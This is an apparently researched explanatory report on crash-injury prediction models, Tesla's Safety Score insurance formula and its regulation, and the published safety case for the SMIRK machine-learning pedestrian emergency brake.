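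It seems odd that the model with more inputs did worse. The inputs themselves were not at fault. When Lubbe and Kiuchi refitted both sets of inputs to the German data, the AUC was 0.907 for the full set and 0.891 for the base set. They suggest that the added inputs have different effects in the two countries, and the published coefficients allow a more exact explanation. At a threshold of 1.3%, both Japanese models flag everyone with a delta-V above 30 km/h. At lower speeds, they give these risks for a single impact:

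| Delta-V of 30 km/h or less | Base model | Full model (belted, under 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Near side | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Far side | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Rear | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The base model therefore in effect flags every side impact and any other impact above 30 km/h. The full model does almost the same, but it does not flag belted people under 55 in slow far-side impacts. Apart from cases with missing data, every severely injured person whom the base model flagged and the full model missed must have been in that group.

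The effect of a far-side impact also differed between the two countries. Compared with a rear impact, a far-side impact multiplied the odds of severe injury by 3.0 in the Japanese base model and by 8.5 when Lubbe and Kiuchi refitted it to German data. Multiple impacts raised the odds by 10% in Japan and more than doubled them in Germany. The German far-side coefficient alone would have put the missing group above the threshold. The base model's far-side coefficient was also too low for Germany, but its estimate of 1.4% happened to fall just above the threshold.

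These differences may not be real. The researchers compared about 20 coefficients and found only these two significant differences, one at the 10% level and one at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

The test is also little evidence of calibration, because the thresholds were reset on German data. A carmaker that kept its Japanese threshold could have missed far more patients or raised far more false alarms. The outcomes differed too. The Japanese models predict severe injury as police record it, while Lubbe and Kiuchi used an Injury Severity Score above 15. In this German sample, police had recorded about 21% of people as severely injured or killed, but only about 2.5% had a score above 15. A model could predict police-recorded injury in Germany perfectly and still give risks about eight times too high for a score above 15.

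### What happened in Japan

*Validation of Injury Prediction Model of Japan and URGENCY of United States* (Mukaigawa, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2015) tested URGENCY abroad more directly, comparing it with models from Honda and Nihon University on 116 Japanese crashes. The fuller Japanese model ranked the cases best, with an AUC of 0.77. This result favours a local model, though the sample is small and comes from one university and hospital project.

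Japan's own service, D-Call Net, started trials in 2015 and alerts hospitals that can send a doctor by helicopter. *Evaluation of Threshold Used by Advanced Automatic Collision Notification System*, by Miyoshi, Koase and colleagues, describes its model, which Toyota and Nihon University fitted to data on drivers from 2.8 million Japanese records. The service applies the same model to front passengers and recommends sending a doctor when the predicted risk reaches 5%.

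Miyoshi and colleagues report that in the first 374 crashes, the system missed no severely injured people and overestimated the injuries in 29% of crashes. They also report that 108 crashes, again 29%, exceeded the threshold, so nearly every high-risk alert must have been a false alarm. The absence of misses is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because there were hardly any severely injured people to miss. They count 56 crashes above the threshold that needed emergency treatment, which is consistent with the other figures only if almost none of those injuries qualified as severe.

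False alarms were most common in frontal crashes, at 54%, probably partly because the cars with D-Call Net were mostly mid-size or larger, while the model used one risk curve for everything from small cars to large SUVs. Splitting that group by size reduced the estimated rate to 42%. So even within one country, the mix of vehicles can differ from the mix in a model's training data if a service starts in the more expensive cars.

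Delta-V is also a problem in Japan. Tanase, Katsumata and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Differences between D-Call Net Based and Accident Data Delta-V*, explain that D-Call Net's risk curves use delta-V calculated from crash records, while its live alerts use delta-V measured by the airbag controller. The two generally agree when a car moves in a straight line but can differ when it spins.

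An injury prediction can be wrong even when the delta-V is correct, because delta-V does not show how long the change in velocity takes. In *In-Depth Accident Study on D-Call Net Vehicles by Medical Engineering Collaboration*, Kiuchi, Shinohara and Ishikawa describe a driver who hit a crash absorber at an expressway exit at 128 km/h. D-Call Net received a delta-V of 100 km/h and calculated a 100% risk of death or serious injury, but the driver was unhurt because the absorber had spread the deceleration over more than a quarter of a second.

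### Transport time in South Australia

Countries also differ in what happens after a crash. Nishimoto, Kubota and Ponte (2024), in *A vehicle occupant injury prediction algorithm*, fitted a model to South Australian crash records and then added the time taken to get a patient to hospital. Compared with times of up to an hour, the odds of death or serious injury were 1.6 times as high for 61 to 90 minutes, 3.3 times for 91 to 120 minutes and 4.9 times for more than 120 minutes. These ratios came from a smaller, more detailed database. Adding them to the model as coefficients raised its AUC from 0.70 to 0.73.

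Delay can plausibly turn a survivable injury into a fatal one, but it is less clear how it could cause the original injury. Part of the effect may therefore come from long ambulance journeys starting on remote, fast roads. If so, the coefficients would be misleading in a country where ambulance journeys are slow because of city traffic.

*A study on injury prediction for ACN vehicles based on speed limit* (Kubota, Nishimoto and Ponte, 2021) describes another Australian model, designed for cars with only basic crash notification. It uses the speed limit and does not need delta-V. The model missed fewer than 10% of the seriously injured and raised false alarms for 45.1% of people with minor injuries. The speed limit is easy to look up anywhere, but how closely drivers keep to it varies from place to place.

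### Age and sex

Models from different countries give different estimates of how much age matters. The table shows the factor by which each model multiplies the odds of serious injury.

| Model | Crash data | Aged 55–64 | Aged 65 or over | Female occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnStar, 2017 | United States | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Subaru, simplest version | United States | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Japanese full model | Japan | 1.6 | 2.3 | Not used |
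| The same, refitted | Germany | 0.5 | 1.5 | Not used |

The American models account for whether anyone in the car is of that age or sex, while the others treat each person separately, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The German figures are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for people aged 65 or over runs from about 0.6 to 3.6, which includes both the Japanese and OnStar estimates.

Lubbe and Kiuchi left age out of their model because it was not statistically significant. The training data included about 50 severely injured people, so this result is weak evidence that age doesn't matter. Leaving age out also makes a model harder to apply in another country. Suppose 20% of occupants in the original country are 55 or over and have 3.3 times the risk of younger people. The average risk is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.46 times that of a younger person. In a country where 40% are 55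 or over, it is 1.92 times. A model without age would predict about a quarter too few severe injuries there. Recalibration could correct the total but not the errors for each age group.

The evidence on sex is even less consistent. The OnStar and Subaru models were both trained on data from the same federal crash programme, yet a female occupant raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. Ejima and colleagues dropped sex from their other three versions. TRL's *Equitable Occupant Protection Report* lists sex, age and stature among the characteristics important to injury severity. A coefficient for sex may partly reflect differences in height, seating position or choice of car, and these vary between countries.

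Injury prediction also requires information about the car's occupants. According to Hetz, Rosch and colleagues (2024), in *Interobserver variability in preclinical assessment of collision variables following traffic accidents*, the automatic emergency call required in new European car models sends no such information. Their project with the Dresden crash researchers VUFO addresses this with a tool in which rescue staff enter what they see at the scene. Hetz and colleagues list age and gender among the tool's inputs, while an earlier presentation by Schubert and colleagues lists age but not gender.

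The German project predicts injuries to each part of the body separately, so each outcome is very rare. Only 82 of 5,583 people in frontal crashes had the type of chest injury Schubert and colleagues wanted to predict. With the usual threshold of 50%, their model found 9 of them but still classified 98.5% of all cases correctly. With a lower threshold, it found 60 but raised 548 false alarms.

### Pedestrians

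D-Call Net and the German tool calculate risks only for people in the front seats. Researchers have also built models for pedestrians, but limiting both missed injuries and false alarms is even harder with these models. In *Development of a pedestrian injury prediction model*, Ponte and Nishimoto (2018) fitted such a model to South Australian police data, using only the vehicle's speed. To keep missed injuries to 10%, they had to set the alarm threshold at 23 km/h, and the model then overestimated the injury in 84% of the less serious cases.

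*Development of an Algorithm to Predict Pedestrian Injury Severity* (Nishimoto, Mukaigawa and Ponte, 2015) compared models from Japan and South Australia at 40 km/h. The Japanese model gave a 29% risk of death or serious injury for a 50-year-old hit by a saloon car, and the South Australian model gave a 34% risk of death or admission to hospital. The two risks are similar, but they are for different outcomes. The South Australian model also gives a risk above 10% at a speed of zero, probably because many minor collisions are never reported to the police.

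In *Development of an injury prediction algorithm using GIDAS for pedestrians in Europe*, Gunji, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) used German data to build a model for Honda that predicts injury from collision speed and the pedestrian's age, rather than using a Japanese model. In Japan, Nishimoto, Motomura and Nagaoka (2026) applied their models to about 200 people taken to an emergency hospital, in *In-Depth Study on Pedestrian and Cyclist Crashes Resulting in Transport to Emergency Hospital*. Such a sample can show injuries the models missed, but it is a poor test for false alarms because it leaves out people who did not need an ambulance.

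### The international standard

In 2018, Japan's economy ministry began supporting an international standard for these models. Kiuchi and colleagues trace its development from a Japanese standard, JIS D0889. The international standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), is a 42-page technical specification, ISO/TS 4654. Among its stated uses, it "helps to ensure and demonstrate appropriateness" when a carmaker takes an existing algorithm to a new market, as BMW was doing in 2007.

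The specification advises developers to account for regional differences in crash data, such as older or heavier populations, a mix of large and small vehicles, ambulance response and road quality. It also warns that databases measure speed differently, with some using readings from the car and others using police estimates or the posted limit. As safer cars enter the fleet, developers should re-evaluate a model and may need to recalibrate or replace it. The specification lists age and sex as inputs that may be available and useful. It also covers pedestrians and cyclists, but ISO knew of no system in use that predicts their injuries, because car sensors do not reliably detect those collisions.

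The ISO standard defines the under-triage rate as 100% minus the sensitivity and the over-triage rate as 100% minus the specificity, which removes a common source of confusion. By that definition, Lubbe and Kiuchi's German model had an over-triage rate of 24%, even though 92% of its alarms were false. Kiuchi and colleagues tried a draft of the method on 20 people in D-Call Net crashes, 3 of whom were severely injured. The model had flagged all 20, so the over-triage rate was 100% by ISO's definition and 85% as a share of alarms. Neither figure is a fair estimate for the service, because carmakers had mostly forwarded high-risk cases.

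ISO describes validating a model by withholding part of the data used to build it, which has the same weakness as any random split. Other clauses cover overfitting, whether a model responds properly to obvious physical variables, and spatial and temporal validity. Checking the response to physical variables should reveal that the Australian pedestrian model predicts risk at zero speed, and it would at least raise questions about a German model that predicts higher risk in far-side impacts than in near-side ones. The clause on spatial and temporal validity is the most relevant to a carmaker entering a new country, but it is less than a page long.

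The specification does not include an algorithm or explain how emergency services should act on a predicted risk. Its public text also sets no performance threshold, such as a minimum sensitivity or a largest acceptable drop in performance between countries. A single threshold would be hard to agree on because accepted false-alarm rates vary. Germany's guidance allows false alarms for 50% of people without severe injuries, D-Call Net's target was 61%, and American surgeons accept 25% to 35%.

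The public text doesn't set a minimum number of severely injured people for a test either. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires about 140 severely injured people. At the rate of severe injury in Lubbe and Kiuchi's data, finding that many would mean investigating about 5,600 front-seat occupants. Their two datasets together cover ten years of German crashes and contain 93 severely injured occupants.

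## Tesla's Safety Score, a crash-risk formula used to judge drivers

Injury models make their predictions after a crash, whereas car insurers want to know how likely a driver is to have one. Many insurers now estimate this from telematics, data on braking, speed and other behaviour sent by the car or a phone. Tesla, which sells insurance as well as cars, scores drivers with a formula called the Safety Score. It has published the coefficients of several versions, so outsiders can see how the formula has changed.

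Tesla introduced the score in September 2021 and first used it to decide which owners could try a test version of its driving software, beginning with those who scored 100. The formula predicts collisions while a person is driving, so this use relied on the assumption that careful drivers would also supervise software carefully. Tesla now uses the score mainly to price insurance. According to Tesla, a customer's monthly premium depends on the score, the car, the home address, the mileage and the cover chosen. Tesla assumes a score of 90 for new customers and can then change the premium every month.

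### From hard braking to a score out of 100

Tesla's *Safety Score* sets out version 3.0, which dates from April 2026. With the coefficients rounded, the formula is

PCF = 0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.008^T × 1.002^F × 1.181^D × 1.030^N × 1.040^S × 1.011^U

PCF is the predicted collision frequency, in collisions per million miles. The base rate of 0.328 applies to a driver with zero for every behaviour. B and T are the percentages of braking and turning that are too hard, and F is the percentage of following that is too close. N, S and U are the percentages of driving done late at night, too fast and without a seat belt. D is 1 if the car has shut off its self-driving features because the driver ignored three warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise. Count regressions for roads also produce multiplicative formulas like this one, though Tesla describes its method only as "statistical modeling".

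Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines hard braking as the time spent slowing at more than 0.3g, as a percentage of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1g. The same amount of hard braking therefore counts for more if the driver otherwise brakes gently. A driver who slows at more than 0.1g for 100 seconds in a day, and at more than 0.3g for 3 of them, has a value of 3%. A gentler driver who slows at more than 0.1g for only 60 seconds has a value of 5% for the same 3 seconds of hard braking.

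The next step converts the frequency to a score:

Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

These constants give exactly 100 to a driver at the base rate. If M is the product of all the behaviour multipliers, the same equation can be written as

Score = 100 − 18.8 × (M − 1)

The Safety Score measures only relative risk, because the base rate cancels out. A driver with twice the minimum risk scores 81 whether that minimum is 0.3 or 3 collisions per million miles. The formula could therefore predict far too many collisions for everybody without changing anyone's score.

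### How the formula changed

The table shows how much each behaviour raises the predicted collision frequency, per percentage point unless stated otherwise.

| | First version | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of data | 6 billion | 30 billion | 22 billion | 26.5 billion |
| Base rate per million miles | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Hard braking | 13% | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| Aggressive turning | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
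| Unsafe following | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Forced disengagement (yes or no) | 32% | 27% | 32% | 18% |
| Collision warnings (each per 1,000 miles) | 1.4% | 0.9% | Not used | Not used |
| Late-night driving | Not used | 6.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Speeding | Not used | 0.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| No seat belt | Not used | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Some of these changes come from new definitions. Version 2.1 counted speeding only above 85 mph, while version 2.2 also counts driving 20% faster than the car in front. Since version 2.1, late-night driving has covered 11 pm to 4 am, and later hours count more. An hour from 3 am counts nearly five times as much as one from 11 pm. Under version 2.2, a night-shift worker with the maximum late-night value but otherwise faultless driving would score 87. This seems to conflict with Tesla's statement that its premiums do not depend on factors outside drivers'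 control.

Other changes follow from Tesla dropping collision warnings as an input. Hard braking and warnings often happen together, so braking's weight in the formula probably came to include some of the warnings' effect. The base rate also had to rise. For cars that could not measure following distance, version 2.1 assumed 15.6 warnings per 1,000 miles, presumably a typical figure. An otherwise faultless driver with that many warnings had a predicted frequency of 0.58 under version 2.1, almost the same as version 2.2's base rate of 0.57. The higher base rate therefore doesn't mean that driving had become more dangerous.

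A driver with a hard-braking value of 3 and zero for everything else would get these results:

| Version | Predicted collisions per million miles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 93 |
| 2.1 | 0.83 | 91 |
| 2.2 | 1.08 | 80 |
| 3.0 | 0.65 | 81 |

Between versions 2.2 and 3.0, the prediction fell by 39% but the score rose by only one point, because the base rate cancels out. Between the first version and version 2.2, the prediction rose by a tenth but the driver lost 13 points. By then, hard braking had a larger multiplier and Tesla had made the conversion from prediction to score harsher. A driver with twice the minimum predicted risk lost 15 points in the first version and 22 in version 2.2.

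### Why the prediction fell by 39%

The fall is too large to be chance. Even at version 3.0's base rate, 26.5 billion miles would include about 8,700 collisions, enough to estimate an overall rate to within a few per cent, but not enough to justify the eight decimal places Tesla prints. The steeper multipliers for braking and speeding can't explain the fall either. At version 2.2's caps of 5.2% for hard braking and 10% for speeding, where those multipliers add most, version 3.0 still predicts 27% fewer collisions.

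The two versions also describe the miles differently. Version 2.2 predicts collisions per million miles driven, while version 3.0 predicts them per million miles without Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. This software, known as FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. Excluding FSD miles but not FSD collisions would raise the collision rate. Excluding both would lower it only if FSD miles had a higher collision rate than the rest. If a fifth of miles were on FSD, the rate on those miles would have to be about 1.5 per million, nearly five times version 3.0's base rate, to explain the fall in the rate between versions. That is hard to believe, and it would contradict the score of 100 that Tesla gives FSD miles. Drivers may instead have used FSD for their riskier journeys, leaving safer ones in the manual data.

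The fleet may have changed too, since newer cars are better at avoiding collisions. But Tesla introduced version 2.2 in April 2025, only a year before version 3.0, so the fleet is unlikely to have improved that much between the two datasets unless they covered very different periods.

A change in what counts as a collision seems more likely. For example, counting only impacts that fire an airbag would give a much lower rate than counting every bump. Similarly, a change in how British police graded injuries altered the number recorded as serious. This explanation is a guess, because Tesla's explanations of the formula do not define a collision. Such a change would not show up in the scores unless it also altered the relative effects of the behaviours.

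### A score of 100 for the software's miles

Version 3.0 combines a driver's own score with a fixed score for FSD:

Combined score = (share of miles on FSD × 100) + (share of other miles × driver's score)

If the driver in the example uses FSD for 60% of their miles, their combined score rises from 81 to 92.5. With the same share of FSD miles, a driver who scores 60 would gain 24 points and one who scores 100 would gain nothing, so the rule most helps drivers with the lowest scores. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that the rule first applied to new policies in Arizona, Illinois, Indiana, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia. Tesla extended it to two more states by 28 April, according to Tesla North's *Florida and Maryland Tesla Owners Can Now Lower Their Insurance* (2026).

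The score falls linearly as predicted collision frequency rises, so averaging scores is a valid way to average collision frequencies. A score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 collisions per million miles, the lowest frequency the formula can predict. Tesla assigned this figure to FSD rather than calculating it with the formula, which excludes FSD miles. If FSD actually had the same collision rate as the example driver, 0.65 per million miles, the correct combined score would remain 81 however much the driver used FSD.

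The figure is the same for every road, software version and driver. Tesla does not apply it to miles driven with Autosteer (its simpler lane-keeping feature) or adaptive cruise control. The combined score counts those miles at the driver's own score.

The rule also weakens the penalty for not supervising FSD. A forced disengagement multiplies predicted collisions by 1.18, which reduces an otherwise perfect driver's score to 96.6 for that day. The published formula applies this penalty only to the miles driven without FSD, so it shrinks as the share of miles on FSD grows. If 90% of the month's miles were on FSD, the penalty could not reduce that driver's combined score below 99.7.

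Tesla says it leaves FSD miles out of the behaviour measures to keep the focus on manual driving, but it gives no safety reason for scoring those miles at 100. On a sales page, it says only that the rule leads to a higher score and lower premiums over time. Tesla publishes separate collision statistics for FSD but does not use them to justify the figure when it explains the score.

A discount for FSD could still be fair if the software prevents collisions. Tesla's insurance business loses money if it undercharges, but Tesla also sells FSD and gains when drivers use it more. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* describes an alternative discount of up to 10% on certain types of cover for customers not on version 3.0. The 10% cap limits how much an insurer can lose if the software doesn't prevent collisions.

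### What Tesla has shown about accuracy

Tesla says that version 2.2 was more accurate than its predecessor and that version 3.0 improved the assessment of collision risk. Its public explanations give no AUC, no comparison of predicted with observed collisions, and no test on drivers, regions or vehicle models that were not used to fit the formula. Insurers file their rating plans with state regulators, so those filings may include such tests.

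Data from billions of miles of driving does not replace these tests. Each version of the score uses one published set of coefficients for all Tesla models and every state. Fitting the formula without one state or model at a time, then testing it on the one left out, could show, for example, whether hard braking indicates the same crash risk in Chicago traffic as on rural roads in Texas.

Scoring drivers can also change how they drive. Most of the fleet's miles probably came from people whose premiums did not depend on the score. Someone whose premium does depend on it might drive through a yellow light to avoid braking hard, and would get a better score for doing so. From version 2.1, the score excludes hard braking when a car with a newer computer detects a yellow light. This removes that incentive in those cars, but a test on past drivers would not show how well the formula works on people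 who are trying to raise their scores.

Tesla's Canadian page, *Safety Score Beta*, still gave the first formula in January 2026. Tesla had converted the coefficient for collision warnings from miles to kilometres and left the others unchanged. The company doesn't say how many of the original 6 billion miles were driven in Canada, or whether it checked the formula's predictions there.

For older cars that cannot measure following distance, Version 3.0 uses a default value of 22% unsafe following, which raises predicted collisions by 4%. It then raises the conversion constant so that an otherwise faultless driver still scores 100. A habitual tailgater in such a car therefore loses no points for tailgating. The effect is small, because even 60% unsafe following raises predicted collisions by only 12%.

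In version 2.1, Tesla printed a lower constant for older cars when the adjustment should have raised it. With that constant, a faultless driver would score only 91. If the figure is not a misprint, drivers of those cars lost nine points because of their hardware.

### Lawsuits over false warnings

The first formula penalised drivers for forward collision warnings, which the car issues when it calculates that it may hit something ahead. False warnings also counted as bad driving. In this formula, ten extra warnings per 1,000 miles raised predicted collisions by 15%.

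In 2023, Ricky Stephens, a customer in Illinois, sued Tesla's insurance business in California. InsideEVs reports that the suit cited drivers who had received random warnings with no visible danger, and sought repayment and an injunction against the alleged false advertising. Judge Brad Seligman of Alameda County Superior Court let the consumer-protection claim proceed, according to Teslarati. He dismissed the breach-of-contract claim but allowed Stephens to amend it. Coverager's *Legal challenges against Tesla Insurance* mentions a similar suit by another owner, Shawn Schneider, against State National Insurance Company.

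Owners also sued Tesla over the warnings themselves. *Tesla Forward Collision Warning Lawsuit Survives Dismissal Motion* covers a case in which an owner named Santiago alleged that Tesla knew of the defect when it advertised premiums based on actual driving. These rulings let the claims proceed but do not establish that the warnings were false or that anyone overpaid.

Version 2.2 dropped the warnings from the score in 2025. Electrek notes that Tesla did so quietly, and Tesla's list of key changes in that version mentions only the new definition of speeding. False alerts may still lower scores through hard braking. *Class Action Says Tesla Vehicles Plagued by False Collision Alert Defect* describes an Illinois complaint that false alerts can also make the car brake by itself. Tesla excludes hard braking under cruise control, Autosteer and FSD, but lists no exclusion for automatic emergency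 braking while a person is driving.

### California's ban

California does not allow insurers to use scores like Tesla's to set premiums. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, bases premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. Since 1989, insurers have had to take the safety record from the state's list of traffic convictions and at-fault crashes. The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets the insurance commissioner add other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, and treats the use of any unapproved factor as unfair discrimination. Tesla sells insurance in California without using the score, and offers the score to customers there for education only.

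A California bill, AB 311 (the *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026*), would have let drivers choose telematics instead. Its text argues that official records partly reflect where police patrol, citing a 2022 study that found more speeding stops in neighbourhoods with more non-White residents, even after adjusting for how fast people drove there. That is a reasonable argument for measuring driving directly, but it doesn't show that any particular score predicts collisions well.

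The bill would have required insurers to give the commissioner their scoring models, weights and validation studies in confidence, and would have allowed independent audits. In Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again*, Carmen Balber of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objects that Proposition 103 made everything used to set a premium public, while telematics scores are private by nature. Tesla does publish its score's coefficients, but not its validation evidence.

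AB 311 would not have let Tesla use version 3.0 unchanged. The bill's July 2026 text limited data collection to speed, abrupt braking, stopping at signs and red lights, and frequent lane changes, and it ruled out data on the time of driving. Only two of the formula's seven inputs, hard braking and speeding, clearly fit these limits. The state's insurance department opposed the bill. A Senate committee shelved it on 13 August (CalMatters, *AB 311*, 2026), and it failed for the session (Darmiento, *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies*, 2026).

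### Maryland's survey and the six-month rule

Maryland lets insurers use driving scores but, with a few exceptions, does not let them make the scores a condition of cover. For its *Telematics Survey Report* (2025), the Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed 18 insurers, 16 of which had telematics programmes. The data they reported collecting included forced Autopilot disengagements, so Tesla was probably one of the insurers. Nine of the 16 had a written governance programme for their algorithms, and two more were preparing one. The published findings do not cover how accurately the scores predicted claims.

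In 2023, telematics lowered the price of 31% of enrolled policies at renewal and raised the price of 24%. The regulator later told legislators that customers had only about a 31% chance of a reduction. That slightly understates the chance, because the policies with no change include some that had not yet come up for renewal. Among policies whose price changed, 57% became cheaper. However, a price change in either direction does not show whether a score is accurate.

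In testimony held by the Maryland General Assembly, the regulator said it receives many complaints from customers who do not understand or accept why their premiums changed. A state bill, SB 351, would let customers correct or appeal their data. According to LegiList's *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance* (2026), the bill would also stop insurers from raising certain premiums more than once every six months, which would conflict with Tesla's monthly pricing. The Senate passed it 30 to 13 on 5 March 2026, and LegiScan's *MD SB351* (2026) lists a House hearing on 31 March.

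## A safety case for a learned emergency-braking component

Tesla publishes the coefficients of its Safety Score but not evidence of how well they predict collisions. Engineers who build braking and steering systems follow a stricter convention and write a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

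The safety claim applies only within the system's operational design domain, meaning the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A sound safety case for emergency braking on dry country roads does not cover braking in a city at night, even if the hardware and software are the same.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. They believe it was the first fully open safety case for a driver-assistance system. SMIRK's neural network is old by now, but the safety case is still useful because anyone can check its argument against the test counts.

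### Three standards for one brake

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken radar cable or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how strictly they must develop and test the part.

An emergency-braking system can also be dangerous when nothing is broken, for example if low sun dazzles a working camera. ISO 21448 covers these cases. Borg and colleagues describe its process as testing known hazardous scenarios, searching for unknown ones, and changing the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

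ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in production vehicles. It adds requirements for the data as well as the model, so it would address problems such as a training set without any construction workers. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

None of the three documents states how often a neural network may miss a pedestrian, so the developer has to choose a figure and justify it.

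### What SMIRK is designed to do

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. If this falls below 4 seconds, the system uses a neural network called YOLOv5 to detect pedestrians in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

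The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane rural roads with clear markings, in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, either of which could be fatal. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver can do almost nothing about. They turned these hazards into numerical targets, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and adapted most of the targets from earlier work.

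### Training images from a simulator

The image data must be relevant to the design domain, cover it completely, be balanced between groups of people, and be accurately labelled. For example, the images must match the format that the car's own sensors produce and include every type of pedestrian expected in the domain.

The researchers generated all the images in the simulator, using eight human figures. Each figure went through 616 scenarios, crossing or walking along the road in front of a stationary car at different speeds, angles and distances. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, served as objects that should not trigger braking.

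The researchers aimed to make SMIRK's eight pedestrian figures resemble the people in Swedish pedestrian deaths, then raised the share of women to reduce bias. People under 20 make up 12% of those deaths but 27% of pedestrian accidents. One of the eight figures is a child (12.5%), so using deaths rather than accidents more than halved the share of children.

Borg and colleagues split the data by pedestrian figure rather than at random. The network was trained on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business-casual clothes. Engineers from another company, who had not worked on the model, tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This is a more demanding test than a random split, much like leaving out one hospital or one state. But although the full dataset contains every type of pedestrian in the design domain, the training part contains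 only three adults.

### Detection targets and results

A detection counts as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. A badly placed box around a real pedestrian is therefore a false positive, even though braking for it would be right. These are the results on the 208,884 images in the final test set, with and without the check for unfamiliar inputs:

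| Target | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row slightly understates performance because it also counts images with no pedestrian. When a pedestrian was present, the detector found them 99.9% of the time without the check and 98.0% of the time with it.

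Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row does not support this. The written requirement is that SMIRK misses the pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the check switched on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The same row shows that misses cluster within sequences. If each image had an independent 2% chance of a miss, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure is six times higher. When SMIRK misses a pedestrian in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next, so a low error rate per image is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

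### The check for unfamiliar inputs

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds it from them. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. The researchers switched this check off within 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders.

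SMIRK needs this check to meet its target for false positives. The check rejected every plain shape in the test set, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false positive removed. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where there is least time to react.

Most of the misses also involved one pedestrian, the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of them, compared with 203 for the child and 13 for the businesswoman. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the worker in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The rate for all the pedestrians together is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked separately whether SMIRK met its targets for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, but not for the worker.

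This is probably because the worker looked least like the three adults in the training data. Adding workers to that data might fix this, but other unfamiliar kinds of pedestrian could have the same problem. SMIRK also treats any object it has rejected once as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. Leaving the decision to the driver is a reasonable fallback in a driver-assistance system, but it would not work in a driverless car.

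### Braking tests

The researchers then tested the whole system in the simulator. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once, and added 13 scenarios with plain shapes. They reran all the scenarios with small random changes.

SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios. The other two counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. In one of them, a pedestrian who started 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. Full braking on dry asphalt can stop a car from that speed in about 16 metres, so distance alone does not explain why the car had barely slowed.

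Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in each. The system test therefore did not reveal the weakness that appeared in thousands of still images.

### The argument, and what rests on simulation

To turn this evidence into a safety case, Borg and colleagues used AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with an argument that supports a broad claim with narrower ones, and supports those with documents. SMIRK's case has 34 documents, even though its design domain is tiny.

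The top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within the design domain. The researchers support it by arguing that the requirements follow from the hazards, the data are sufficient, they trained the model appropriately, independent tests confirm its performance, and it still works inside the complete system. In AMLAS, the correctness of the earlier hazard analysis is an explicit assumption. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the car could be dangerous even if the argument has no other flaws.

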